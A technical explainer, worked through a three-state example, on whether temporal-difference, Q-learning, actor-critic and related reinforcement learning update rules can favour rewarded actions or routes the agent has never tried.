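# Can value-based and actor-critic training favour rewarded actions the agent has never taken?

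## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards rather than from being shown the right action. After it acts, the agent receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm changes the agent so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. Engineers have used reinforcement learning for board games and robot control, and they now use it to train language models.

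Every such change starts from something the agent did. For some algorithms, this roughly means that training can strengthen only behaviour that has already occurred, because if the agent has never carried out a rewarded sequence of actions, there is no success to reinforce. But many algorithms also learn an estimate of how good each situation or action is, and they train the agent against that estimate as well as the rewards. The estimate can cover situations the agent has never met and actions it has never taken, which raises the question of whether training can favour rewarded behaviour that the agent has not yet shown. Researchers in AI alignment took up this question in a dispute over whether training turns agents toward reward as such. It also matters in practice, because a developer who expects to see a bad strategy at least once before training strengthens it is relying on the answer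 being no.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce the exchange between an agent and its environment to three signals. The state is the information the agent uses to choose, the action is its choice, and the reward is a single number the environment returns afterwards. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game of chess.

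The reward defines the agent's task, so a poorly chosen reward defines the wrong task. If designers reward a chess program for taking pieces, it may find a way to take pieces but still lose the game. Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as part of the environment, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because they hold that an agent must not be able to change its own task at will. This is a convention of the theory, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent in a real system will be unable to change its reward.

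What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the second step counts as 9. In the right-hand form of the equation, which matters most for what follows, the return now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next moment.

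A small example shows how these quantities behave. It has three states, A, B and C, and a discount of 0.9. Three episodes are on record:

- From A, the agent goes right to C, takes action x, and the episode ends with reward 0.
- From B, the agent goes right to C, takes action y, and the episode ends with reward 10.
- From A, the agent goes left, and the episode ends with reward 1.

The move into C pays nothing. C also offers a third action, z, which nobody has taken. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and C is the same place whether the agent came from A or from B. Cut into single steps, the record looks like this:

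| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0 | C |
| C | x | 0 | end |
| B | right | 0 | C |
| C | y | 10 | end |
| A | left | 1 | end |

The episode from B has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. From A, going right returned 0 and going left returned 1, so left is the better choice at A if we compare only whole episodes. The table also shows that going right from A and then taking y would return 9, although no episode contains that combination.

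### Policies, values and critics

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state; the usual notation is π(a|s). Two kinds of value describe how well a policy does. The state value is the expected return from a state if the agent follows the policy from there on. The action value is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

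$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s] \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

Much of the question depends on the superscript π, which specifies the policy the agent follows. The value of going right from A is 0 under a policy that always takes x at C, 9 under one that always takes y, and 4.5 under one that chooses x or y with equal probability. We therefore can't say whether going right is a good move without specifying what the agent will do next. Under the best possible policy, the value is at least 9 whatever z pays, because the agent can always take y.

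Because the return is recursive, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This is called the Bellman equation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, derives two large families of algorithms from this equation.

One family is value-based learning, and its best-known method is Q-learning. Q-learning learns action values, and its policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. The other family is actor-critic learning, which keeps a separate policy and trains it using a value estimate. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the actor as the policy and the critic as the estimate of a value function. Both families differ from a bare policy gradient, which changes the policy's parameters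 directly to raise the expected return and needs no learned values.

The word "critic" is used in different ways. Sutton and Barto do not call a method actor-critic if it learns state values only to subtract them as a baseline from the observed return. They require that a critic also be trained using its own estimates. In the wider usage, a critic is any learned V or Q used to train the policy or choose its actions. This usage has the advantage of separating the question of whether a system has a critic from the question of how the critic learns.

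### Learning a guess from a guess

The obvious way to learn a value is to wait for the end of the episode, note the return, and average such returns over many episodes. These are Monte Carlo returns. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does not wait. After a single step from state s to state s′ it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The gap is the TD error:

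$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The algorithm then moves V(s) a fraction α of the way, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α is called the step size. If the episode has ended, V(s′) counts as 0. In the example every estimate starts at 0, so the first update can pass on only actual reward, while later updates can also pass on the estimated value of the next state.

Bootstrapping means training an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a drive home. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip, but after 25 minutes is stuck in traffic and estimates another 25 minutes to go. A Monte Carlo learner must wait until the driver gets home to correct the original estimate, whereas a TD learner immediately shifts it toward 50 minutes, using the new estimate of the remaining time before the actual time is known.

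A TD error can therefore be positive on a step that brings no reward. The move from A to C has a reward of 0, but it can produce a positive error once the estimate for C has risen. In their chapter on animal learning, Sutton and Barto remark that such a rise in estimated value has the same status in learning as a reward. How much of C's value reaches A depends on which of C's actions the target takes into account, and this differs between algorithms.

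### Where the data come from

Sutton and Barto call a method on-policy if it evaluates or improves the same policy that makes the decisions, and off-policy if it learns about a different one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead calls an algorithm on-policy if it trains only on recently generated steps, and off-policy if it can also use steps that its current policy did not produce. The two definitions classify most algorithms the same way, but the first is based on which policy the algorithm learns about and the second on which data it can use. Textbook Q-learning updates on each step as it happens and stores no past steps, but it is still off-policy because it estimates the value of the best policy while following a more exploratory one.

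Actor-critic methods can be on-policy or off-policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) lists examples of both, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is on-policy, and deep deterministic policy gradient, which is off-policy.

Off-policy methods usually draw on a replay buffer, a store of past steps. In the routine that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes, the agent adds each step to the buffer as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Once the buffer holds enough steps, the algorithm updates both actor and critic on small random samples, sometimes several times for each new step. The oldest entries drop out as new ones come in. The algorithm may therefore train many times on a step the agent took only once, such as y at C. Entries also don't record how the agent reached a state, so the row "C, y, 10, end" doesn't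 show that the agent had come from B.

### What "never done" can mean

Arguments about whether training can run ahead of behaviour often treat three different situations as one.

An untried route is a sequence of steps that the agent has never carried out as a whole, although it has taken each step at some time. Going right from A and then taking y is one example. The table already contains everything needed to value this route correctly, spread over two episodes, so the only question is whether the algorithm combines the pieces. This is usually called stitching, and it relies on C being the same state in both episodes. If y gave a reward of 10 only to agents arriving from B, stitching would value the route incorrectly.

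An untried action is one that the agent has never taken in the given state, so no data show its result. At C that action is z, and its value cannot be worked out from the five rows. Sutton and Barto treat this as a serious problem for methods that average observed returns, because an untried action has no returns to average and the purpose of action values is to compare the alternatives. The proof that Q-learning reaches the optimal values does not help, because it assumes that every action in every state continues to be updated. If the values are stored in a table with one cell for each action, the cell for z keeps its starting value. z therefore ranks below y if every cell starts at 0, but above every other action at C if every cell starts at 20, even though there is no evidence in its favour. A neural network has no separate cells, so its estimate for z can change when training changes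 the estimates for x and y, though not necessarily in the right direction.

The standard remedy is exploration. An agent that acts at random a small fraction of the time will eventually take z. This happens quickly in a world of three states, but in a large world the agent will never try most possible actions in most possible states.

In the remaining situation, the data contain no trace of a source of reward. Suppose the environment also contains a state D that gives a reward of 100, and that no recorded step enters D, leads toward it or resembles one that does. An estimator can at least assign a value to z, because z is on the list of actions at C and has recorded neighbours, but it has no such basis for estimating the value of D. If z happened to lead to D and a network happened to rate z highly, the estimate would be right by luck. This holds only if the network has no data about D from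 any source. A network trained before its reinforcement learning began, as a language model is, may already have learned about sources of reward that appear in none of its own episodes.

The answer can differ from case to case. The same algorithm may reliably credit the untried route, assign an arbitrary value to z, and be unable to favour D. People who insist that reward reinforces only what happened may have different cases in mind from those who insist that critics can also favour behaviour that hasn't occurred.

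### Implicit lookahead

In ordinary usage, a program looks ahead when it works through possible continuations before choosing, using a model that predicts what each move leads to, as a chess program does. In implicit lookahead, the training signal favours a future the agent never experienced, although nothing simulates that future. In the example, an update would show implicit lookahead if it favoured going right at A over going left, even though the agent got 0 the one time it went right and 1 the one time it went left.

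A stored number can do this because it may already contain the result of a comparison. Sutton and Barto observe that optimal action values in effect cache the results of all one-step searches, so an agent that has them only needs to pick the action with the largest value. Their observation assumes that the agent has already learned the correct values, which is a strong condition.

Another of Sutton and Barto's examples shows the effect with imperfect values and very little data. Eight episodes pass through a state M, of which six end with reward 1 and two with 0. Only one of the eight began in another state, L, moved to M without reward, and ended with 0. The obvious estimate for the value of M is 3/4. For L, Monte Carlo averaging gives 0, the single return observed there, which fits the record perfectly. TD learning, run over the same eight episodes until it settles, gives L a value of 3/4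 because L led to M, even though no episode went from L to a reward. Sutton and Barto expect the TD answer to predict future episodes better, provided that what happens after M does not depend on how the process got there. Building a statistical model of the process from the record and solving it would give the same answer, though TD learning builds no such model.

Value that reaches a state in this way fades unless continued reward maintains it. In a simulation of animal conditioning, Sutton and Barto train one stimulus, say a tone, to predict an event such as food. They then present a second stimulus, say a light, before the tone and withhold the food. The light gains predictive strength although food never followed it. With further trials this gain fades, because the tone loses its own strength when food no longer follows it.

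Lookahead in this sense is a property of the update. The agent does not need to represent the route from A through C to the reward of 10, or to represent reward at all. A high number stored for "right" at A is enough to change what the agent does, and the number does not show why it is high.

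## What moves the policy: sampled actions or the critic's opinion of all actions

A critic's high value for an action affects the policy only through an update rule. Suppose that in state C, the critic values x at 0, y at 10 and z at 20, although the agent has never taken z. The value of 20 may be wrong, but we take it as given here and leave aside how a critic could reach it without data. The policy at C gives x a probability of 0.899, y 0.1 and z 0.001, so the average value under the policy is 0 + 1 + 0.02 = 1.02. Some update rules would barely change z's probability for a very long time, while others would switch the policy to z at once.

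### Reinforcing the action that occurred

The oldest of these rules is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for networks that choose their outputs at random. Its derivation takes three lines. For a single decision, the expected reward is the sum of each action's reward weighted by its probability, and we want to know how it changes with the policy's parameters θ:

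$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)$$

$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla \pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

The last step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. It matters because the right-hand side is now an average over actions drawn from the policy. The agent can therefore draw one action, observe its reward, and use R(a)∇log π(a) as an estimate that is correct on average. Williams's rule is

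$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where α is the step size and b is a baseline, a reference level that the reward has to exceed. Williams proved that, with one step size throughout, the average update equals α times the true gradient. For an episode of several steps with one reward at the end, the rule adds up ∇log π over all the steps and multiplies the total by r − b. Every action in a well-rewarded episode becomes likelier, including those that contributed nothing.

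To apply this at C, let the policy be a softmax over one score per action, so π(a) is exp(θ_a) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The derivative of log π(a) with respect to the score of action b is 1 − π(b) if b is the action taken, and −π(b) otherwise. Suppose the agent takes y, receives 10, and uses the average value of 1.02 as its baseline. Subtracting the baseline leaves 8.98, so the scores of x, y and z change by −8.07, +8.08 and −0.009 times the step size.

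So z's score falls slightly. With a step size of 0.1, its probability still rises from 0.0010 to about 0.0016, because x's score falls much further and the probabilities must add up to 1. But z becomes less likely relative to y, falling from 1/100 of y's probability to about 1/225. The critic's estimate for z barely affects these changes. If it were −20 instead of 20, the baseline would be 0.98 and z's score would still move by −0.009.

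### The policy gradient theorem

In a task with many steps, changing the policy also changes which states the agent reaches, and it is not obvious that one could compute the gradient without knowing how. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that one can. Their argument starts from the fact that a state's value is the average of its action values, V(s) = Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a), and applies the product rule:

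$$\nabla V(s) = \sum_a \big[\nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) + \pi(a|s)\,\nabla Q(s,a)\big]$$

The policy's parameters do not affect the reward for a given action or where that action leads, so by the Bellman equation ∇Q(s,a) is just γ times the expected ∇V of the next state. Substituting the same formula for that state, and then for the one after it, gives

$$\nabla V(s_0) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$$

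where d(s) counts the expected visits to s, with later visits discounted.

The theorem's inner sum runs over all actions, taken or not, so the theorem does not limit learning to actions the agent has taken. That limit arises when an algorithm has to estimate Q. Using the observed return in place of Q gives an estimate only for the action taken, which leads back to REINFORCE. A learned critic estimates Q for every action, and the algorithm can use all of these estimates or only the one for the action taken.

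In the outer sum, however, a state with d(s) = 0 contributes nothing. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that when only a few states give rewards, a policy that reaches none of them has a gradient of exactly zero, however bad the policy is. State D from the earlier example, which has a reward of 100, is one such unreached state.

### Why rare actions move slowly

For a softmax with separate scores, the gradient reduces to a short expression. Define the advantage of an action as A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which at C is −1.02 for x, 8.98 for y and 18.98 for z. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages sum to zero, so most of the terms cancel and leave

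$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = d(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)$$

An action's score moves in proportion to its advantage times its current probability. For one visit to C, this product is −0.917 for x, +0.898 for y and +0.019 for z. The score for z therefore rises only about a forty-seventh as much as the score for y, even though the critic's estimate for z is by far the highest.

The same numbers are the average of the sampled updates. When the agent draws x, the disappointing result raises z's score by 0.001, and when it draws y, z's score falls by 0.009. Weighted by how often each happens, these changes almost cancel. Almost all of z's 0.019 comes from the one visit in a thousand when the agent draws z itself, which raises z's score by 18.96 if the critic is right. Until that happens, a sampled learner has received no update that favours z over the other actions.

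With exact gradients, the factor π(a) slows learning but doesn't prevent it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that softmax gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy, given a small enough step size and starting states that cover the whole environment. But this can take a very long time. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) study a choice among three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second-best option starts with five times the probability of the best and nearly the same advantage, so its score grows more than four times as fast. The policy drifts toward the second-best option and takes over 7,000 updates to escape. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. Poor options lower the average, which gives a mediocre but common option a positive advantage and makes it even more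 common. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) adds that the time to escape can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

Randomness in the samples does not reliably move a policy away from an action it strongly favours. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) reports that when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, the average and variance of the usual gradient estimate both fall to near zero, so neither signal nor noise changes the policy much. The paper proposes an estimator that keeps some variance in this situation, so noise in the rewards can move the policy away from that action.

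Mei and Osband's remedy weights each term by a gate that depends on the advantage multiplied by how surprising the action is. In its strictest form, the gate discards every action with a negative advantage. They prove that this removes the trap near a wrong action if the best action holds a fair share of the remaining probability. But the gate multiplies π(a) rather than replacing it. At C, the strict version would raise y's score by 0.81 and z's by 0.018.

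Engineers more often add a term that rewards the policy for staying random. One version in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, the log barrier, adds a push proportional to 1/n − π(a) to each action's score, where n is the number of actions. For z, the push is 0.332 times the strength of the term, so a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.033, which is more than the critic's value of 20 contributes. The more common entropy bonus pushes small probabilities up less strongly, but *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that under it no action's probability shrinks to zero in the limit. Such terms can make an untried action more likely without any critic, but they only raise the chance that it is tried, and they would push z up just as much if it were worth −20.

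### What a state-value baseline can and cannot do

Many systems learn only V(s) and use it as the baseline b. V(s) is one number for the whole state, so it cannot indicate that action z is better than action y. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because, as Sutton and colleagues explain, the action probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0 and any quantity that is the same for all actions drops out.

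On a single sample, the baseline changes the sizes of the score updates and can change their signs. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of C at 12. If the agent takes y and receives 10, the return is 2 below the estimate, and the scores of x, y and z move by +1.80, −1.80 and +0.002. The untaken actions gain in proportion to their probabilities, so x gains 899 times as much as z. An agent with optimistic state values will therefore move away from whatever it just did without being steered toward any particular alternative. The critic has more influence one step earlier, through the TD error on the move into C.

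### Updating every action at once

An algorithm with action values can evaluate the inner sum of the theorem directly. Asadi, Allen and colleagues, in *Mean Actor Critic*, do this for a finite list of actions. At each state the agent visits, the actor's update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,\hat{Q}(s,a)$$

with the critic's estimate Q̂ for every action, whether or not the agent executed it. At C this gives −0.917, +0.898 and +0.019 on every visit. A baseline now has no effect even on a single update, for the reason just given.

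In *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) developed the idea independently and extended it to continuous actions, where the sum becomes an integral. According to *Fourier Policy Gradients* (2018), an unpublished draft by Sutton and others had called the idea the all-action policy gradient. Ciosek and Whiteson observe that the actor's update need not include the action the agent takes, which is used to move the agent to the next state and to train the critic. They also prove that, when both use the same critic, the all-actions estimate has the same average as the sampled one and a lower variance.

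The two methods make the same update on average, but they treat an action the agent hasn't taken differently. The sampled method hasn't yet given that action its rare, large push, whereas the all-actions method has given it a small one at every visit to the state. A sampled method that uses observed returns also updates z's score from what z actually yields. If z's true return is 0, the first trial lowers its score, while the all-actions method would keep raising it until the critic's estimate was corrected. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the critic in this way. It should do well where the critic predicts accurately for actions that weren't executed, and may do worse than the sampled kind elsewhere.

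The experiments support the method more than they test that worry. On Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, it averaged 178 points against 157 for the best sampled-action method, and on Lunar Lander the two were level. It clearly beat the published policy-search results used for comparison on three of five Atari games. On Beam Rider, it settled into always moving left while shooting and never found anything better, even though it used estimates for all actions.

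### Removing the brake

The all-actions gradient still contains π(a), which the natural gradient removes. An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move, while a natural gradient step limits how far the policy's probabilities move. A natural gradient step can therefore change the score of a very rare action a lot, because this barely changes the probabilities. The method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to each parameter. Following work by Kakade in 2001, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that both π(a) and the visit count cancel for a softmax with one score per action. Each score then moves by its advantage alone, up to a constant: −1.02, +8.98 and +18.98.

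If the critic's values stay fixed and the step size is 0.1, five natural-gradient updates raise z's probability from 0.001 to 0.58, while five all-actions updates with the same nominal step size raise it only to 0.0015. The natural gradient can do this only if it has an advantage estimate for z, which the returns of sampled actions alone don't provide when z has never been sampled. The exact cancellation holds in the tabular case, but need not hold for each action in a network with shared weights.

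Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for robot control, trains the actor toward a target that the critic defines. *AFU* (Perrin-Gilbert, 2024) gives the quantity that soft actor-critic's actor minimises, which is the average of τ log π(a) − Q̂(s,a) over actions drawn from the policy. The temperature τ sets how strongly this objective favours randomness. The minimising policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q̂/τ). With a temperature of 10, the weights at C are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so z gets a probability of 0.67. The current policy does not appear in the target, so z's rarity so far does not affect its target probability.

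It does affect how quickly the actor gets there. With separate softmax scores, the gradient of this objective again carries the factor π(a), and the first push on z is 0.085, larger than 0.019 but still small. In practice, it helps that the algorithm draws these actions afresh at stored states and has the critic score them without executing them. An action with a probability of one in a thousand will turn up many times in such draws even if the agent never takes it.

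A system can also choose actions directly from the critic, without a separate actor. *Expected Policy Gradients* (2017) mentions doing this "soft-greedily". Q-learning chooses fully greedily, so it takes z at once, even if the critic values z at only 10.01. Sutton and colleagues considered this a weakness of value-based methods, because an arbitrarily small change in one estimate can change which action the agent chooses.

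The table shows the outcome of each rule. The last column shows what would happen to z if the critic valued it at −20. The first three rows give score changes before multiplying by the step size, and the last two give target or resulting probabilities.

| Rule at C | x | y | z | z, if valued at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradient, agent took y | −8.07 | +8.08 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| All-actions gradient | −0.917 | +0.898 | +0.019 | −0.021 |
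| Tabular natural gradient | −1.02 | +8.98 | +18.98 | −20.98 |
| Soft target, temperature 10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Greedy choice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Following the critic's slope

When actions are numbers, such as the force on a joint, a policy can output a single action with no probabilities at all. The deterministic policy gradient, which Silver and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which Ciosek and Whiteson derive as a special case of their own theorem, trains such a policy by asking in which direction the critic's estimate rises:

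$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s)\,\nabla\mu(s)\,\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big]_{a=\mu(s)}$$

Suppose the policy outputs the action μ(s) = 1, and near 1 the critic's estimate increases by 10 for each unit of force. If the policy's only parameter is the action itself and the step size is 0.05, the action moves to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. This can happen even if the agent has never applied a force of 1.5, because the update follows the slope of the critic's estimate and doesn't require that action to have been sampled.

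Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3 train their actors in this way. They add random noise to the executed actions, so the data usually cover some neighbourhood of the current action, but the actor's update is not confined to that neighbourhood. Ciosek and Whiteson also note that the theory assumes the critic's slope is correct, whereas in practice the critic is trained to match values. Its values can be nearly correct everywhere while its slope points the wrong way at the action the actor uses.

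The slope depends only on the critic's values near the current action, so if the critic assigns a far higher value to a force of 5, with a dip in between, the actor at 1 will not move toward it. Perrin-Gilbert describes how actors in DDPG and TD3 get stuck in local optima like this. When new data shift the critic's peak to a distant action, the peak's height changes smoothly but its position jumps, and an actor that climbs step by step may be unable to follow. A deterministic actor therefore moves readily to untried actions next to its current one but can miss much better ones elsewhere. Greedy choice over a list of actions, by contrast, picks the action with the highest estimate, wherever it is.

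### Credit for what another action would have achieved

Another line of work spreads credit from observed outcomes to actions the agent did not choose at that moment. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, object that standard methods value an action only from trajectories that contain it. They turn the question round: given that the agent reached a certain state, how likely is it that it had started with each of the available actions? They write this hindsight probability as h and show that, leaving aside the immediate reward r,

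$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1} \gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a|s,S_k)}{\pi(a|s)}\,R_k\Big]$$

where S_k is the state k steps later and R_k the reward received on leaving it. The expectation runs over whatever the agent happens to do, with no requirement that it begin with a.

With a third action added at A, a detour that also leads to C, the policy might choose left with probability 0.5, right with 0.4 and the detour with 0.1. Of the episodes that reach C, 80 percent then began with right and 20 percent with the detour. Dividing these shares by the policy's probabilities gives a ratio of 2 for right and for the detour, and 0 for left. If the agent now goes right and collects 10 from y, the episode adds 0.9 × 2 × 10 = 18 to the estimates for both right and the detour. (Only half of all episodes reach C, so if the agent always took y there, the average would be the correct 9.) The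 detour gains from an episode in which the agent did not take it, so hindsight credit can favour the detour followed by y even if the agent has never tried that route.

The method can give an untried action a share of later rewards only if it uses a network that generalises from similar actions. The theorem requires π(a|s) to be above zero, which the detour satisfies even if the agent has never taken it. But the agent has to learn h by predicting which actions it actually took, and if it has never taken the detour, no recorded arrival at C began with one. A table of hindsight probabilities would therefore put the detour at 0, and the method would give it no share of later rewards.

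Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, build on this with COCOA, a family of methods that estimate whether the agent would still have got the reward had it acted differently. As *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) summarises it, the method weights an outcome, typically the reward itself, by how much more likely a given action makes it than the policy's usual mix of actions does. For the detour and a reward of 10, the weight is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 if the agent always takes y at C. Meulemans and colleagues call their methods model-based, and if the agent has never tried the detour, a model has to extrapolate the probability of the outcome after it.

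*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a related aim. It uses information from after the decision to separate an action's effect from outside noise. Recent versions for language models have a second model estimate how a conversation would have gone if one turn had been different. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, cautions that the resulting score depends on the model that produces it, and that changing the substitute turn changes the quantity being estimated. These methods give the actor more detailed information than a single return does, but for actions without data they rely on the same kind of guess as a critic's value for z.

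### Generalisation without a critic

If each action has its own score, as assumed so far, a sampled update can favour only the action that occurred. But real policies are neural networks, in which actions and situations share weights, and this seriously weakens the claim that a plain policy gradient can strengthen only what the agent has already done.

Williams's rule already lets a reward in one situation change what the agent does in others. For a simple unit that outputs 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, each weight changes by the reward times the output minus p, times the input on that connection. A weight therefore changes only when its input is active, and the change affects every other situation in which that input is active. If one input indicates an open door, a reward for walking through one open door makes the agent more likely to walk through others, including doors in rooms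 it has never entered.

The same happens between actions in one state. Sutton and colleagues describe a policy whose scores are weighted sums of features, φ(s,a) being the list of features of action a in state s. Taking y then changes z's score by

$$\Delta\,\text{score}(z) = \alpha\,A(y)\,\Big[\phi(y) - \sum_b \pi(b)\,\phi(b)\Big]\cdot\phi(z)$$

With one private feature per action, this gives the −0.009 found above. If y and z also share a feature that x lacks, the same single trial of y, with the same advantage of 8.98, raises z's score by 8.06. That is almost as much as y gained without the shared feature. The update involves no trial of z and uses the critic's estimate for z only in the baseline.

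If z shares its extra feature with x instead, the same trial of y lowers z's score by 8.09, because z's score falls with x's. The policy extends reinforcement to any action its features treat as similar to the rewarded one, regardless of that action's value. Valuing z at −20 would leave both figures nearly unchanged, but under the all-actions rule with separate scores it would reverse the direction of z's change. The arithmetic shows that a network can generalise this way, but not how strongly a given network does so or which actions it groups together.

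Guarantees proved for separate scores can also fail when weights are shared. Mei and Osband construct a case in which two states pull a common parameter in opposite directions and their gated method converges to a mediocre policy. In their test on handwritten digits, with a network that shared its weights across all images, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient.

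Once z is likely enough that the agent tries it, the update includes a real reward, so it matters less whether the critic or the reinforcement of similar actions made z more likely. Before that, the two sources call for different precautions. Removing the critic eliminates one way that training can favour an untried action, but reinforcing similar actions can still make the policy more likely to choose it.

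## What the critic is trained toward, and how value reaches routes never followed

The critic's estimates, which the update rules above use, are also learned. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes a target and moves its estimate toward it. The usual targets rest on different assumptions about what the agent will do next. In the three-state example, the choice of target determines whether going right at A, which returned 0 the only time the agent tried it, gets a higher or lower estimate than going left, which returned 1.

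### Four targets for the same step

The step leads from A to C and brings no reward, and the agent then took x. Suppose the critic is a table whose entries for C have settled at 0 for x and 10 for y, while the entry for z is still at its starting value of 0.

A Monte Carlo critic uses only the observed return, which is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The 10 that the agent received for y in another episode does not affect this return.

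Sarsa takes its name from the five items it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. It keeps the reward from the step itself and takes the rest from the table, using the entry for the action a′ that the agent took next:

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

At C the agent took x, so the target is again 0.9 × 0 = 0.

Expected Sarsa replaces that one entry with an average over everything the policy might do at the next state:

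$$R + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')$$

If the policy takes x and y equally often, the target is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.5. Q-learning uses the highest entry, whatever the policy does:

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The highest entry at C is 10, for y, so the target is 9. Going left ends the episode immediately, so there is no later value to estimate and the target is 1 under every rule.

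| Target | Value for going right at A | Better action at A |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0 | left |
| Sarsa, recorded next action | 0 | left |
| Expected Sarsa, x and y equally likely | 4.5 | right |
| Q-learning | 9 | right |

All four critics learn from the same five recorded steps. Two of them prefer going right because their targets count y as a possible next step after A, although the agent has only taken y after coming from B. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (2000), Singh et al. use the term "hypothetical" for actions like this, which an update uses but the agent did not execute.

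### What bootstrapping adds and what the max operator adds

Three of the four targets bootstrap, but one of those three still gives 0, so bootstrapping alone is not enough here. Sarsa can join two episodes only where they share both a state and the action taken there. If both episodes had taken x at C and then received different rewards, the entry for x would reflect both outcomes, and some of the better outcome's value would reach A.

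A critic that learns state values combines experience from different episodes more easily, because it stores one value for C regardless of which action the agent takes there. The two recorded visits to C returned 0 and 10, so V(C) settles at 5 and the target for the step from A to C is 4.5. V(A) settles at 2.75, the average of 4.5 and 1. The TD error is then +1.75 for going right and −1.75 for going left, so an actor trained on these errors makes going right more likely, without a max operator or any action-value estimates. With Monte Carlo returns, V(A) would be 0.5 and the errors would be −0.5 for going right and +0.5 for going left, so the actor would make going left more likely.

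So bootstrapping pools the experience of different episodes. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) show that, in environments with finitely many states, a measure of how much trajectories pool determines the percentage by which TD learning reduces the squared error of the estimates. The benefit can be enormous or zero, and in the example it would be zero if the episode from B had passed through some other state instead of C. The benefit is especially large for comparing actions, because two routes that soon reach the same state share the estimate for everything after it, so an error in that estimate affects both alike. Cheikhi and Russo prove that the error of TD learning in such comparisons depends on how long trajectories take to cross, while the error of direct estimation generally grows with the length of the whole task.

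The max operator makes Q-learning's target independent of the current policy. If the policy takes y at C with probability p and otherwise takes x, Expected Sarsa's target for going right is 9p, which exceeds 1 only if p is above 1/9. The policy from the previous section took y with probability 0.1 and z with probability 0.001. With z valued at 0, the target is 0.9, so an averaging critic would still prefer going left. As the agent learns to take y on its visits from B, p rises and the preference at A reverses. Q-learning reaches the same preference as soon as the table has a good entry for y, even if the policy hardly ever takes y.

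The max operator also applies to wrong entries. If the entry for z is too high, it becomes the target for every step into C.

### Longer returns

Many systems use a target between a single step and the whole episode. An n-step return adds up the rewards of n recorded steps and only then uses an estimate:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(S_{t+n},a')$$

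With n = 1, this is the Q-learning target of 9. With n = 2, the recorded steps from A include x, the bad choice at C, so the episode ends before any estimate enters and the target is 0. An n-step target can switch to a different continuation only after its n recorded steps, so it credits an untried route only if those recorded actions were good.

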